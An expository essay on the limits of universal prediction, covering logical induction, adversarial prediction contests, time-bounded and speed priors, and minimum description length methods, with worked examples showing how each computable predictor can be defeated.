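A logical inductor does learn in this way. It is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits by buying and selling these shares at a logical inductor's prices while risking only a limited amount.

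This condition prevents the inductor's price for a sentence from approaching zero unless the axioms refute the sentence. A trader could buy one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. If the price went to zero, the trader would acquire more and more shares, each of which might still pay $1. The condition rules out this combination of limited losses and unlimited possible gains.

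To use an inductor for ordinary data, we add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which the axioms do not mention, and let each stand for one bit. The inductor's probability for a string x is its probability that the first bits match x. Write P∞(x) for the value that this probability approaches as the days go on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) for every string x,

where C is a positive constant. The claim that logical induction dominates the universal prior in the limit is therefore correct. They also prove that M does not dominate P∞.

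The reason is that if a program lists infinitely many statements consistent with the axioms, P∞ gives positive probability to all of them being true together. Suppose the i-th bit marks the i-th sentence of arithmetic as true or false. A program can list the rules for marking sentences consistently, such as that the bits must mark every theorem true and give a sentence and its negation opposite values. P∞ gives positive probability to the bits obeying all these rules. M's probability that the bits obey the first n rules goes to zero as n grows, because otherwise a program fed with coin flips would have a positive chance of printing a complete and consistent set of truth values, which is impossible.

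Domination holds only for the limit, P∞, which no program can calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the inductor would still satisfy the definition of a logical inductor if its prices on day 23 were replaced with zeros. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any particular day.

The inductor's probabilities on each day are computable. If we give it one new bit a day and predict the next bit from that day's probabilities, the resulting predictor is computable, so some computable sequence defeats it. The inductor learns every sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, so the sequence that defeats it must take longer than polynomial time to compute. P∞ is limit-computable, so a program with a halting oracle can construct a sequence that defeats it too.

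A logical inductor also gives reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has worked out whether they are true, which M was not designed to do. For example, if no efficient method predicts certain very distant digits of π, the inductor eventually gives each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7. Dai lacked a theory of this kind of uncertainty when arguing with Yudkowsky about bets on busy-beaver numbers.

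### Contests over computing time

We can also restrict the hypothesis class by limiting how much computation each hypothesis may use. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), Bill Hibbard studied how the choice of limit matters in a game between a predictor and an evader. In every round, each side chooses a bit, knowing only the other's earlier choices. The predictor wins if the bits match, and otherwise the evader wins. Ordinary prediction is the special case where the evader ignores the predictor's choices and so outputs a fixed sequence.

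Hibbard proved that for any computable time limit, a single predictor eventually wins every round against each evader that stays within the limit. Like Legg's predictor for time-limited sequences, it copies the first program that agrees with the data. The difference is that it runs evader programs and gives each one the record of the predictor's guesses. A wrong program can cause at most one error before the predictor discards it, and only finitely many programs come before the true one, so the predictor eventually stops making errors.

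An evader can use the same method and write the opposite bit, so it eventually wins every round against all predictors that stay within the time limit. The two results are compatible because simulating every possible opponent takes far longer than the limit allows, so the winner is whichever side has enough extra computing time to do it. Random guesses still win half the rounds against any opponent, but pseudorandom guesses do not, because a strong enough opponent can simulate the program that generates them.

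Hibbard suggests that a time limit of 2ⁿ steps for the n-th bit is generous enough for any sequence in the physical world. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations, and 2ⁿ exceeds that number for n > 400. Legg's predictor learns every sequence within this limit, but it would take too long to run in our universe. Hibbard leaves open whether a faster predictor could learn every sequence that the universe can generate. This seems unlikely, because generating the sequence that defeats a predictor takes hardly more work than running the predictor.

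Hibbard also tested the contest in software, using small programs that learned their opponent's behavior with lookup tables. A program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. For a wide range of settings, one side eventually took all the computing resources and kept them, although more frequent random choices made the contest stable. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because giving winners larger tables already favors such an outcome. Hibbard still thought that similar contests in financial markets, war and politics might help explain rising inequality, and that AI could give a small group of people more control.

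In 2011, Hibbard proposed using the contest to rate predictors. A predictor rates higher if it can defeat opponents whose running times grow faster. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) argues that Hibbard's way of measuring growth was somewhat arbitrary, and surveys alternatives.

### A mixture with a time limit

A forecaster can get a computable version of the universal prior by limiting the length and running time of programs. The forecaster chooses a reference machine, a length limit of N bits and a time limit of T steps for each prediction. They then treat all strings of N bits as equally likely, and the machine runs whatever program a string begins with. A program of k bits begins 2^(N−k) of the 2^N strings, so it gets a weight of 2^(−k).

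If a program fails to give a probability for the next bit within T steps, we count its answer as 1/2. Every program is then a valid predictor, so we do not need to know which programs stop, and the mixture's probabilities for the next bit sum to 1. On every sequence, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any k-bit predictor within the limits by at most k bits. This is the same guarantee that M provides, but for a smaller class of predictors.

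The guarantee takes a lot of computation. With N = 20 and T = 1,000,000, each prediction takes about 10¹² steps, and with N = 100 and the same T, it takes about 10³⁶. Changing the reference machine also creates a new problem, because a compiler makes programs slower as well as longer and can make some of them exceed one of the limits.

The sequence that defeats this mixture has a short description but is slow to compute. The program that prints it only has to specify N and T, run the mixture and write the less likely bit. If N is large enough, this program is well within the length limit. But it needs about 2^N · T steps for each bit, which exceeds the time limit, so the mixture doesn't include it.

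Schmidhuber's *speed prior* replaces the sharp time limit with a gradual penalty. It is based on a method that runs all programs in turn and computes every computable object as fast as the fastest program for that object, up to a constant factor. The prior gives a total probability of 1/t to all objects that this method cannot compute within time t.

Schmidhuber also uses the speed prior as a theory of the physical world and derives predictions from it. One is that the universe will last 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. Another is that apparently random events, such as radioactive beta decay, follow a fast pseudorandom rule that nobody has discovered. These predictions assume that whatever produces our universe has limited computing resources. A forecaster who adopts a time limit only because their own computer is slow need not assume this.

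### Neth's dilemma

The two main objections to universal priors are that they depend on the reference machine and that they are uncomputable. The standard replies are that the predictions of different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of universal priors cannot use both replies together.

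The first reply relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If every event with positive probability under p also has positive probability under p′, then, with probability 1 under p, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event goes to zero as both are updated on the same data. Universal priors dominate one another, so they meet this condition once normalized.

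Every computable measure gives probability zero to the sequence built to defeat it, because the measure gives each bit of that sequence a probability of at most 1/2, given the earlier bits. Another computable measure may still give the same sequence a positive probability.

For example, let p′ be a fair coin. If a tie counts as a guess of 1, the sequence that defeats p′ is all zeros. Let p give this sequence a weight of 1/2 and the coin the other 1/2. After ten zeros, p gives another zero a probability of about 99.95%, while p′ still gives it 50%. The gap is wider for the event that all remaining bits are zeros, which has a probability of about 99.9% under p and zero under p′, and it grows with each further zero. From the start, p gave this growing disagreement a probability of at least 1/2. Neth cites a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if the Blackwell–Dubins condition fails,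 p always gives positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement.

The two approximations may be based on different reference machines, or they may approximate the same universal prior in different ways. So even if someone found a uniquely natural machine, forecasters would still have to choose how to approximate its prior, and their disagreements might never disappear.

Approximations that give probability zero to exactly the same events converge, so we could accept only those. But then all of them would give probability zero to the defeating sequence of any one of them, which would rule out some computable sequences in advance. Neth objects that the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Averaging p and p′ would settle the dispute between them, but the average has its own defeating sequence.

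A defender could also say that their real probabilities are those of a universal prior, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that anyone can have an uncomputable prior, because a physical agent, human or machine, can plausibly represent and act on only a computable one. Whether an agent can have an uncomputable prior depends on what it means to have a prior, which Neth does not try to settle.

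Neth's argument does not show that approximations usually disagree. The bounded mixture keeps its guarantee against every rival within its limits, whatever other forecasters predict. But two bounded mixtures with different lists may disagree forever on data that only one of them can learn, so each forecaster has to defend the choice of list.

### Can any method count as an approximation?

Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction systems, which practical methods should try to approach. On one version of this idea, progress in machine learning is a series of better approximations to a universal prior. Sterkenburg objects that this description is empty, because any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to some universal prior.

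For any computable predictor, we can build a universal machine that runs it when the input begins with 0 and runs every other program only when the input begins with a thousand ones. If we approximate this machine's prior using only programs of at most 999 bits, only the chosen predictor remains. This holds whether the predictor is good, bad, or always gives probability 1/2. Raising the limit brings in other programs, so this approximation is the first stage of a series that approaches a universal prior.

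The trick requires choosing the machine after the method, as with the rigged machines that favor a particular continuation. If someone fixes an ordinary machine and the limits first, most predictors do not match the resulting approximation. A defender can therefore avoid Sterkenburg's objection by naming a machine in advance, but the theory gives no reason to prefer that machine to others.

Sterkenburg also argues that the ideal provides little guidance for designing a learning method beyond including as many hypotheses as possible. All universal priors converge on every computable source, but no computable approximation does, and the theory does not show which approximations work better with limited data. Sterkenburg recommends asking what a method assumes and which data those assumptions suit.

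### Neural networks as approximations

The case for the ideal is stronger when researchers use it to build something. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on strings printed by randomly generated programs, with a limit on each program's computation. They hoped the networks would learn to predict as a universal prior does, without searching through programs for every prediction.

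If training strings come from a source μ, predicting with μ's own probabilities gives the lowest average log loss. When the source is a universal machine with a time limit and random input, those probabilities are a time-limited version of M. A perfectly trained network would therefore reproduce this bounded prior with much less computation per prediction. Sterkenburg's trick does not apply because the researchers choose the machine before training.

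Real training is limited by the number of samples. A particular 40-bit program turns up about once in a trillion random inputs, so a billion training strings have only about a 0.1% chance of including its output. The network has to predict the outputs of most longer programs by generalizing from other programs. It may do this well, but a low average loss on random programs does not guarantee the limit on regret that the mixture has for every individual program.

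In 2025, Mingard and colleagues examined which functions a network tends to compute before training. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which return true or false for each combination of true-or-false inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes the whole function. Choosing the network's parameters at random gives each function a probability, which serves as a prior.

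They found that this probability falls roughly as 2^(−K̃), where K̃ measures complexity using Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by replacing repeated parts with references to earlier ones. The result did not depend much on how they chose the random parameters. They suggest that networks generalize well because this preference for simple functions matches the structure of real data. They also see a similarity to Solomonoff induction, since the prior includes every function in principle and gives exponentially more weight to simpler ones.

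Sterkenburg calls the finding interesting and possibly significant, but does not think Solomonoff's theory helps to explain it. Every predictor corresponds to some way of compressing data and so prefers what is simple by its own standard. A Lempel–Ziv compressor finds repetitions, but it can't exploit the short program that prints the binary digits of π. If networks share this standard, their success depends on how well it fits the data they are given, and researchers have to establish that fit separately for each kind of data.

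Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, so the finding does not depend on one compressor. But any practical measure is computable, and if it has no upper limit, it badly overrates the complexity of some strings. A short program can find a string that the measure rates above one million bits, as in Berry's paradox.

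## Testing whether minimum description length escapes

Minimum description length (MDL), a statistical method of learning by compression that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, recommends the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data. Since MDL only counts bits and does not require a degree of belief from the forecaster, one might hope that it avoids a defeat that seems to depend on having a prior.

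### Two-part codes and Kraft's inequality

Rissanen's original method uses a two-part code. The first part names a hypothesis, and the second gives the data with the help of that hypothesis. If the hypothesis assigns the data x a probability of ν(x), the second part takes about −log₂ ν(x) bits, which is the hypothesis's log loss on x. The forecaster picks the hypothesis with the smallest total,

L(ν) − log₂ ν(x),

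where L(ν) is the length of the first part. A complicated hypothesis wins only if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first. This discourages overfitting, the mistake of fitting a hypothesis to accidents in the data.

Whoever decodes the description has to know where the first part ends, so no codeword can be the beginning of another. We can give the fair coin the codeword 0, "all zeros" the codeword 10 and "all ones" the codeword 11. The code lengths are then 1, 2 and 2 bits.

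Kraft's inequality states which lengths are possible. If L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on are the lengths of such codewords, then

Σᵢ 2^(−Lᵢ) ≤ 1.

The reason is the same as for prefix-free programs. A series of fair coin flips begins with a given codeword of L bits with probability 2^(−L), and it can begin with at most one codeword.

Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality can be used to build a prefix-free code. We sort the lengths from shortest to longest and, for each length L, mark off a piece of width 2^(−L) on the line from 0 to 1, placing the pieces end to end from 0. Each codeword is the first L binary digits after the point in its piece's starting position. For example, lengths of 1, 2 and 2 give pieces starting at 0, 1/2 and 3/4, which are 0.0, 0.10 and 0.11 in binary, so the codewords are 0, 10 and 11, as above.

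A code length of L bits is therefore equivalent to a prior weight of 2^(−L). The lengths 2, 2 and 1 correspond to weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, exactly those of the three-part mixture. With wᵢ = 2^(−Lᵢ), the total description length becomes

Lᵢ − log₂ νᵢ(x) = −log₂(wᵢ νᵢ(x)).

A mixture adds up the terms for all the hypotheses, while MDL keeps only the largest term, which corresponds to the shortest description. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, note that the hypothesis MDL chooses is the one a Bayesian would consider most probable after seeing the data. Anyone who assigns code lengths to hypotheses has chosen a prior.

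### Running the test on three hypotheses

The simplest MDL predictor compares the shortest description of the data followed by a 0 with the shortest description of the data followed by a 1, and guesses the bit that gives the shorter description. As before, it guesses 0 if they tie, and we append the bit it did not guess.

| Bits so far | Shortest description if a 0 follows | Shortest description if a 1 follows | Guess | Bit written |
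|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0 | 1 |

After the string 10, only the coin is left, so every later step is a tie. The defeating sequence is 10111..., the same one that defeats the mixture.

Poland and Hutter call this method *dynamic* MDL. The *static* method finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and predicts with that hypothesis alone. Static MDL is more common because dynamic MDL requires almost as much computation as the full mixture, according to *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*. Poland and Hutter regard much of machine learning as approximating static MDL, since people often train a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predict with that one network.

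In the static test, "all ones" and the coin both describe the string 1 in two bits. If the tie goes to the coin, the defeating sequence is 110111..., and otherwise it is 10111... again. Either way, the predictor eventually selects "all ones" and gives probability 1 to another 1, but the next bit is 0, so its log loss is infinite from then on. The mixture gave the corresponding 0 a probability of 1/4 and lost two bits.

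Dynamic MDL does better. After the first 1, its description lengths of 3 and 2 bits correspond to 1/8 and 1/4, which become 1/3 and 2/3 after rescaling to sum to 1. It therefore gives the 0 a probability of 1/3 and loses 1.58 bits on it, slightly less than the mixture. This advantage does not extend to longer lists of hypotheses.

### Longer lists and the ideal version

Suppose a program can list the hypotheses and calculate their probabilities and code lengths. The list may be infinite, but finding the shortest description takes only a finite search. If the list includes a fair coin with a 1-bit codeword, the coin describes any n bits of data in n + 1 bits, so a hypothesis whose codeword is longer than n + 1 bits can't give the shortest description. The program may have to treat very close totals as ties. The predictor is then computable, so the diagonal construction in Sterkenburg's proof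 gives a computable sequence that defeats it.

Letting the descriptions be arbitrary programs avoids this result. An ideal version of MDL uses the monotone complexity Km(x), the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. This program needs no separate part for the hypothesis. Poland and Hutter show that Km(x) exceeds the length of the best two-part description based on a computable measure by at most a constant, because one program can contain the measure and use it to decode the rest.

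A program can approach Km only from above, as with K, so this version is uncomputable. With a halting oracle we can calculate Km exactly, by asking whether any program of one bit prints x, then any program of two bits, and so on. Since the lengths are whole numbers, we can recognize every tie. If we then write the bit that MDL does not guess at each step, we get a sequence on which ideal MDL is always wrong, as we did for M.

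### A code with no prior inside the model

The two-part code is awkward for a coin of unknown bias, because there is a continuum of biases and only countably many codewords. The forecaster has to choose which biases to include and how long to make each one's codeword. Normalized maximum likelihood (NML), which Shtarkov defined in 1987, removes this choice. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, report that Rissanen came to see NML as the purest form of MDL.

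In this literature, a *model* is a whole family of hypotheses, such as all biases of a coin. For each string of n bits, find the member of the family that gives it the highest probability, and call that probability the string's best fit. The best fits of all strings add up to some number C, which is more than 1 if different strings favor different members. Dividing by C gives a proper distribution:

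p(x) = (best fit of x) / C.

The code length of x is therefore the log loss of the best member plus log₂ C. The second term is the same for every string of the same length as x. Grünwald and Roos call it the complexity of the model, because it is zero for a single hypothesis and increases as the family grows.

For ten flips of a coin, the best bias for a string with k ones is k/10, and there are "10 choose k" such strings, so

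C = Σₖ (10 choose k) · (k/10)ᵏ · (1 − k/10)^(10−k) ≈ 4.66.

The complexity of the model is log₂ 4.66, or 2.22 bits. The string 1010101010 has five ones, so the best bias is 1/2, which gives a loss of 10 bits. The NML code length is therefore 12.22 bits, more than the 10 bits needed to write the string out. Like Laplace's rule, the coin-bias model can't detect alternation.

A richer model can compress the alternating string. It gives the first bit probability 1/2 and makes the probability of each later bit depend on the bit before it. It has two adjustable numbers, the probability of a 1 after a 0 and the probability of a 1 after a 1. Summing the best-fit probabilities over all 1,024 strings gives C ≈ 8.85, so the model's complexity is log₂ C ≈ 3.15 bits. The alternating string needs one bit for its first symbol and none for the rest, so its total, including the model's complexity, is 4.15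 bits.

| Ten bits of data | Best single bias | Laplace's rule | NML, coin-bias model | NML, previous-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000000 | 0 bits | 3.46 bits | 2.22 bits | 4.15 bits |
| 1010101010 | 10 bits | 11.44 bits | 12.22 bits | 4.15 bits |
| 1101100110 | 9.71 bits | 11.17 bits | 11.93 bits | 12.90 bits |

To choose between the two models, MDL adds the length of a codeword for the model to the code length of the data and picks the model with the smaller total. With a one-bit codeword for each model, the totals for the alternating string are 5.15 bits under the richer model and 13.22 bits under the other, so MDL picks the richer model.

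The third string in the table comes from the sequence that defeats the richer model. To predict the next bit with a model, we can compare the model's best fit to each of the two possible continuations, since C is the same for both. The coin-bias model then predicts whichever bit has been more common, and its defeating sequence is 101010.... The previous-bit model predicts whichever bit has more often followed the current one. If we write the opposite of its prediction each time, and a 1 when there is a tie, we get 110 followed by 1100 repeated forever. In this sequence, zeros and ones are about equally common after a 0, and also after a 1, so knowing the previous bit doesn't help predict the next one. Yet from the fifth bit on, every bit is the opposite of the one two places before it.

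A model that looks back two bits would learn this sequence, but another sequence would defeat it. We could include models that look back any number of bits, with a codeword for each number, but the resulting predictor would still be computable.

### How free of priors is NML?

The table also illustrates the purpose of NML, which is to minimize worst-case regret. Its regret against the best bias is 2.22 bits on every string of ten bits, while the regret of Laplace's rule ranges from 1.44 bits on the alternating string to 3.46 on ten zeros. No other method has a smaller worst-case regret, because NML's probabilities add up to 1. A method that gives some string a higher probability must give another string a lower one, and its regret on that string is above 2.22 bits. In the long run, NML's regret grows by half a bit each time the amount of data doubles. It is about 5.3 bits for 1,000 flips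 and 10.3 for a million.

But NML requires the length of the data to be fixed in advance. For two flips, it gives 00 a probability of 0.400. For three, the two strings that begin with 00 have a combined probability of 0.397. Because these probabilities differ, the distributions for different lengths do not form a single measure. A forecaster who does not know when the data will end therefore needs some other code.

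One alternative is to predict each bit with an estimate from the earlier ones. For example, if k of the first n bits are ones, the forecaster can assign a probability of (k + ½)/(n + 1) to the next bit being a 1. Grünwald and Roos point out that this rule is identical to a mixture over all coin biases weighted by Jeffreys' prior, and that NML, although it is defined without a prior, becomes almost indistinguishable from that mixture on long data.

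For many other models, even the bell curve with an unknown center, C is infinite and NML does not exist. The modern remedy is a *luckiness function*, which multiplies each member's probability by a number before the comparison, so that the code is shorter when the best member has a high number. Unlike prior weights, these numbers don't need a finite total. But someone still has to choose them, and that choice favors some hypotheses before any data arrive.

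### The defenders' reply

Rissanen would not have accepted the defeating sequence as an objection. He did not think data come from a true distribution that statisticians should try to identify. In his view, a model is a language for describing regularities, and MDL aims to use that language as efficiently as possible. Peter Grünwald defends the method in similar terms, arguing that the forecaster states a model class and seeks low regret relative to it, without claiming that it contains the truth.

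The reply is correct about what MDL guarantees. On ten alternating bits, the coin-bias model has a regret of 2.22 bits against the best coin, exactly the guaranteed amount. The sequence defeats the model only in comparison with a predictor outside the model's class, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

However, this does not distinguish MDL from mixing, because a mixture's regret bound also holds on every sequence, without any assumption about the source. And if a forecaster states a class in advance and guarantees nothing outside it, MDL is no longer a candidate for a universal prediction method.

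Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, calls a stronger version of the defense exaggerated, namely that MDL can be used when the truth lies outside the class and Bayesian methods cannot. Anyone can run MDL on such data, but for its predictions to be good, some hypothesis in the class generally has to be close to the truth. Mixtures have similar guarantees under the same condition.

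### The price of keeping one hypothesis

Hutter proved that MDL's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if MDL chooses from a countable list of measures that includes the true one. The convergence is in total variation, which means that the largest error for any event goes to zero, including events about the whole infinite future, such as "every raven from now on will be black". The theorem does not require the observations to be independent or the source to stay the same over time.

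The proof sorts the hypotheses by the ratio of the probability each gives the data to the probability the true hypothesis gives it. If the ratio goes to zero, the hypothesis eventually gives a longer description of the data than the true one does, and MDL stops choosing it. If the ratio stays above zero, the hypothesis's predictions converge to the true ones, so MDL can keep choosing it and still predict correctly in the limit. The hard part is to show that MDL does not keep moving on to ever more complicated hypotheses. Hutter shows this by combining all hypotheses beyond some point on the list into a single mixture and bounding the probability that any of them is chosen infinitely often.

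MDL may never settle on one hypothesis. Hutter gives an example in which MDL can switch forever between a coin with a fixed bias and one whose bias oscillates ever more closely around the same value. Its predictions still converge because the two coins become more and more alike.

MDL can take much longer to learn than a mixture. If every hypothesis on a list is a single sequence and the true one is number 1,000, MDL can make 999 errors, because it follows the first hypothesis that agrees with the data and each error may eliminate only that one. A mixture predicts by weighted majority, so each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the weights fall as the inverse square of the position on the list, the mixture makes at most about 20 errors.

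The gap is just as wide for sources that may be random. If the true measure has weight w, Solomonoff's theorem limits the mixture's expected total squared error to ln(1/w). For static MDL, Poland and Hutter proved a limit of 21/w, which is exponentially larger. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the two limits are about 69 and 3 × 10³¹. Legg and colleagues explain the mixture's limit by analogy with teaching, where a learner's total error is at most the number of bits a teacher would need to state the truth.

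Poland and Hutter give an example that nearly reaches this upper limit. The example has 1,024 hypotheses with codewords of ten bits each. One is "ones forever", which is true. Each of the others predicts ones before a different step, from 1 to 1,023, and zeros from that step on. At each of these steps, one hypothesis that still fits the data predicts a 0 and at least one predicts a 1. Their codewords are equally long, so dynamic MDL has a tie and gives each bit a probability of 1/2. It loses 1,023 bits before it learns the sequence.

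The mixture loses only ten bits because its predictions depend on how many hypotheses support each bit. After 500 ones, 523 of the remaining hypotheses predict another 1 and one predicts a 0, so the mixture gives the 0 a probability of about 0.2%. MDL compares only the best description for each possible next bit, and these two descriptions have the same length.

Legg and colleagues also describe picking a hypothesis at random at each step, with probability equal to its current weight. In this example, that method would wrongly guess 0 about 6.5 times on average. In general, the limit on its errors is proportional to ln(1/w) times a factor that measures how widely the weights can spread over the hypotheses. This method also uses only one hypothesis at a time, so the errors of minimum description length come mainly from always picking the hypothesis with the highest weight.

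Even a class of simple coins can produce the exponential gap. Suppose the true source is a fair coin, and the class also contains a million other coins with biases of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on towards 1/2. All the coins have the same weight. Static MDL's squared errors then add up to at least 11,900, while the mixture's total is at most 14. But Poland and Hutter consider this case tolerable in practice because the error at step n shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for an extremely long time, so large errors don't last long.

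Better weights can also bring MDL's error much closer to the mixture's. For independent observations from a fixed source, later results guarantee that the error falls rapidly if the weights decrease fast enough along the list. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* studies which classes of coins allow MDL to come close to the mixture. Unlike the mixture, which works well with almost any weights, MDL needs a carefully designed code.

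### Predicting from the single shortest program

The same weakness affects ideal MDL. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) studies m(x) = 2^(−Km(x)), which replaces M's sum over all programs with the contribution of the shortest one. On any sequence that is random relative to a computable measure, M exceeds m by at most a constant factor. Researchers had taken this closeness as a sign that the two would predict about equally well.

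However, predictions are ratios, and a constant factor can change a ratio completely. On a computable sequence with a program of k bits, m gives the correct next bit a value of exactly 1 at all but at most k steps, which is better than M does. But m is not a semimeasure, and it may also give the wrong bit a value of 1.

Hutter built a universal machine on which this happens for a very long time. The machine reads 64 bits. If they are all zeros, it prints zeros forever, and if they are all ones, it runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the input. Every other 64-bit word makes it print some number of zeros and then ones forever, with a different number for each word. On the sequence of all zeros, the shortest programs predicting 0 and 1 are equally long for the first 2⁶⁴ − 2 steps, and if the ties go the wrong way, ideal MDL is wrong every time. On the same machine, the probabilities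 M assigns to the wrong bit add up to only about 44. A 64-bit compiler is short by the usual standards, so the invariance theorem offers little protection here.

The errors on a computable sequence eventually stop, but on random data they may not. Program lengths are whole numbers, so m's prediction is always 1, 1/2, 1/4 or some smaller power of 1/2. If a coin lands heads with probability 3/8, the prediction is always off by at least 1/8. Rescaling the predictions for heads and tails to add up to 1 allows values such as 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, but nothing between them, so for a coin with probability 5/12 the prediction is still always off by at least 1/12.

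These errors can lead to bad decisions even with a fair coin. Hutter describes a machine that copies its input to its output but holds back each run of 1s until a 0 arrives. On this machine, a string that ends in 1 takes one more bit to describe than the same string ending in 0, so m favors a 0 by two to one. Suppose the loss is 1 for wrongly guessing 0 and 2/3 for wrongly guessing 1. For a fair coin, the best choice is always to guess 1, which gives an average loss of 1/3 per step, but the MDL forecaster guesses 0 and has an average loss of 1/2. Hutter extends this machine to a universal one on which the excess loss continues forever with high probability.

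K itself is an even worse basis for prediction. It requires the program to stop after printing the data, so a description of n zeros has to specify n. As a run of zeros continues, its shortest description therefore generally gets longer, but it becomes shorter again at lengths that are easy to specify, such as 2²⁰. Hutter shows that predictions based on K can fail to converge even on deterministic computable data.

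Hutter does not expect ideal MDL to fail on sequences that arise in practice, and suggests that modest extra assumptions might rule out these examples. But the examples contradict the claim in Li and Vitányi's textbook that choosing the continuation with the shortest program is eventually as good as choosing the one with the highest true probability.

### Learning with a model that is wrong

Rissanen's defenders do not require the hypothesis class to contain the truth, so an important test for them is how MDL behaves when every hypothesis in the class is wrong. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem on which a standard form of MDL keeps choosing a bad hypothesis no matter how much data it receives.

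The task is to predict a label, 0 or 1, from a list of features. A hypothesis is a classifier, a rule that turns the features into a label. The description of the labels consists of a codeword for the classifier and a list of the examples it gets wrong. If the classifier gets e of m examples wrong, the list takes log₂ (m choose e) bits.

In the construction, one good classifier with a short codeword is wrong 20% of the time, and infinitely many bad classifiers are each wrong 35% of the time. Seventy percent of the examples are hard, and on these each bad classifier's prediction is in effect an independent fair coin toss. On the easy examples, the bad classifiers are always right.

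Suppose there are 100,000 examples, 70,000 of them hard. Each bad classifier has probability 2^(−70,000) of getting all the hard ones right, but among roughly the first 2^(70,000) bad classifiers, one probably does so by luck. If the codeword for classifier number k takes about log₂ k bits, the lucky classifier takes about 70,000 bits to describe in total. The good classifier has a short codeword, but listing its 20,000 errors takes about 72,200 bits. MDL therefore chooses the lucky classifier, which will be wrong on 35% of new examples.

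More data do not help, because both totals grow in proportion to the number of examples. With a good classifier that errs 20% of the time, the construction works for any bad error rate up to about 36%. That gap of about 16 percentage points is the largest the construction can produce. If the codeword for classifier number k takes about 2 log₂ k bits, the limit on the bad error rate halves to about 18%, which is below 20%, so the gap in this example disappears. But for codeword lengths that are any fixed multiple of log₂ k, the construction still works if the good classifier errs rarely enough.

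Grünwald and Langford prove that the Bayesian classifier, which mixes all the classifiers by averaging over them, does just as badly. Its log loss stays low relative to the good classifier's, as the regret bound requires, but it can still get many labels wrong because each error may add only about one bit to the loss. Grünwald and Langford use this fact to bound the error rate. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the Bayesian classifier's long-run average error rate is at most about 8%.

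The failure requires a model that is both wrong and very rich. To turn classifiers into probabilities, the method assumes that a classifier is equally likely to err on every example, which is false here because some examples are hard and others easy. If the assumption were true for the best classifier, the Bayesian method would find that classifier. The set of classifiers must also be rich enough that some member fits almost any labels by chance. Grünwald and Langford concede that people have mostly used this conversion for classifiers that output a range of numbers, and leave open whether the result extends to those.

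A different way of balancing fit and complexity avoids the failure. It picks the classifier with the smallest value of

error rate on the data + √((L ln 2 + ln m) / 2m),

where L is the length of the classifier's codeword in bits. With the figures above, the lucky classifier scores 0 + 0.49 and the good one about 0.20 + 0.01, so the rule picks the good one. Grünwald and Langford prove that its error rate approaches the best available for every source of independent examples, whether or not the model is right. The proof relies on that independence, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a sequence in which each bit depends on what the predictor has just guessed.
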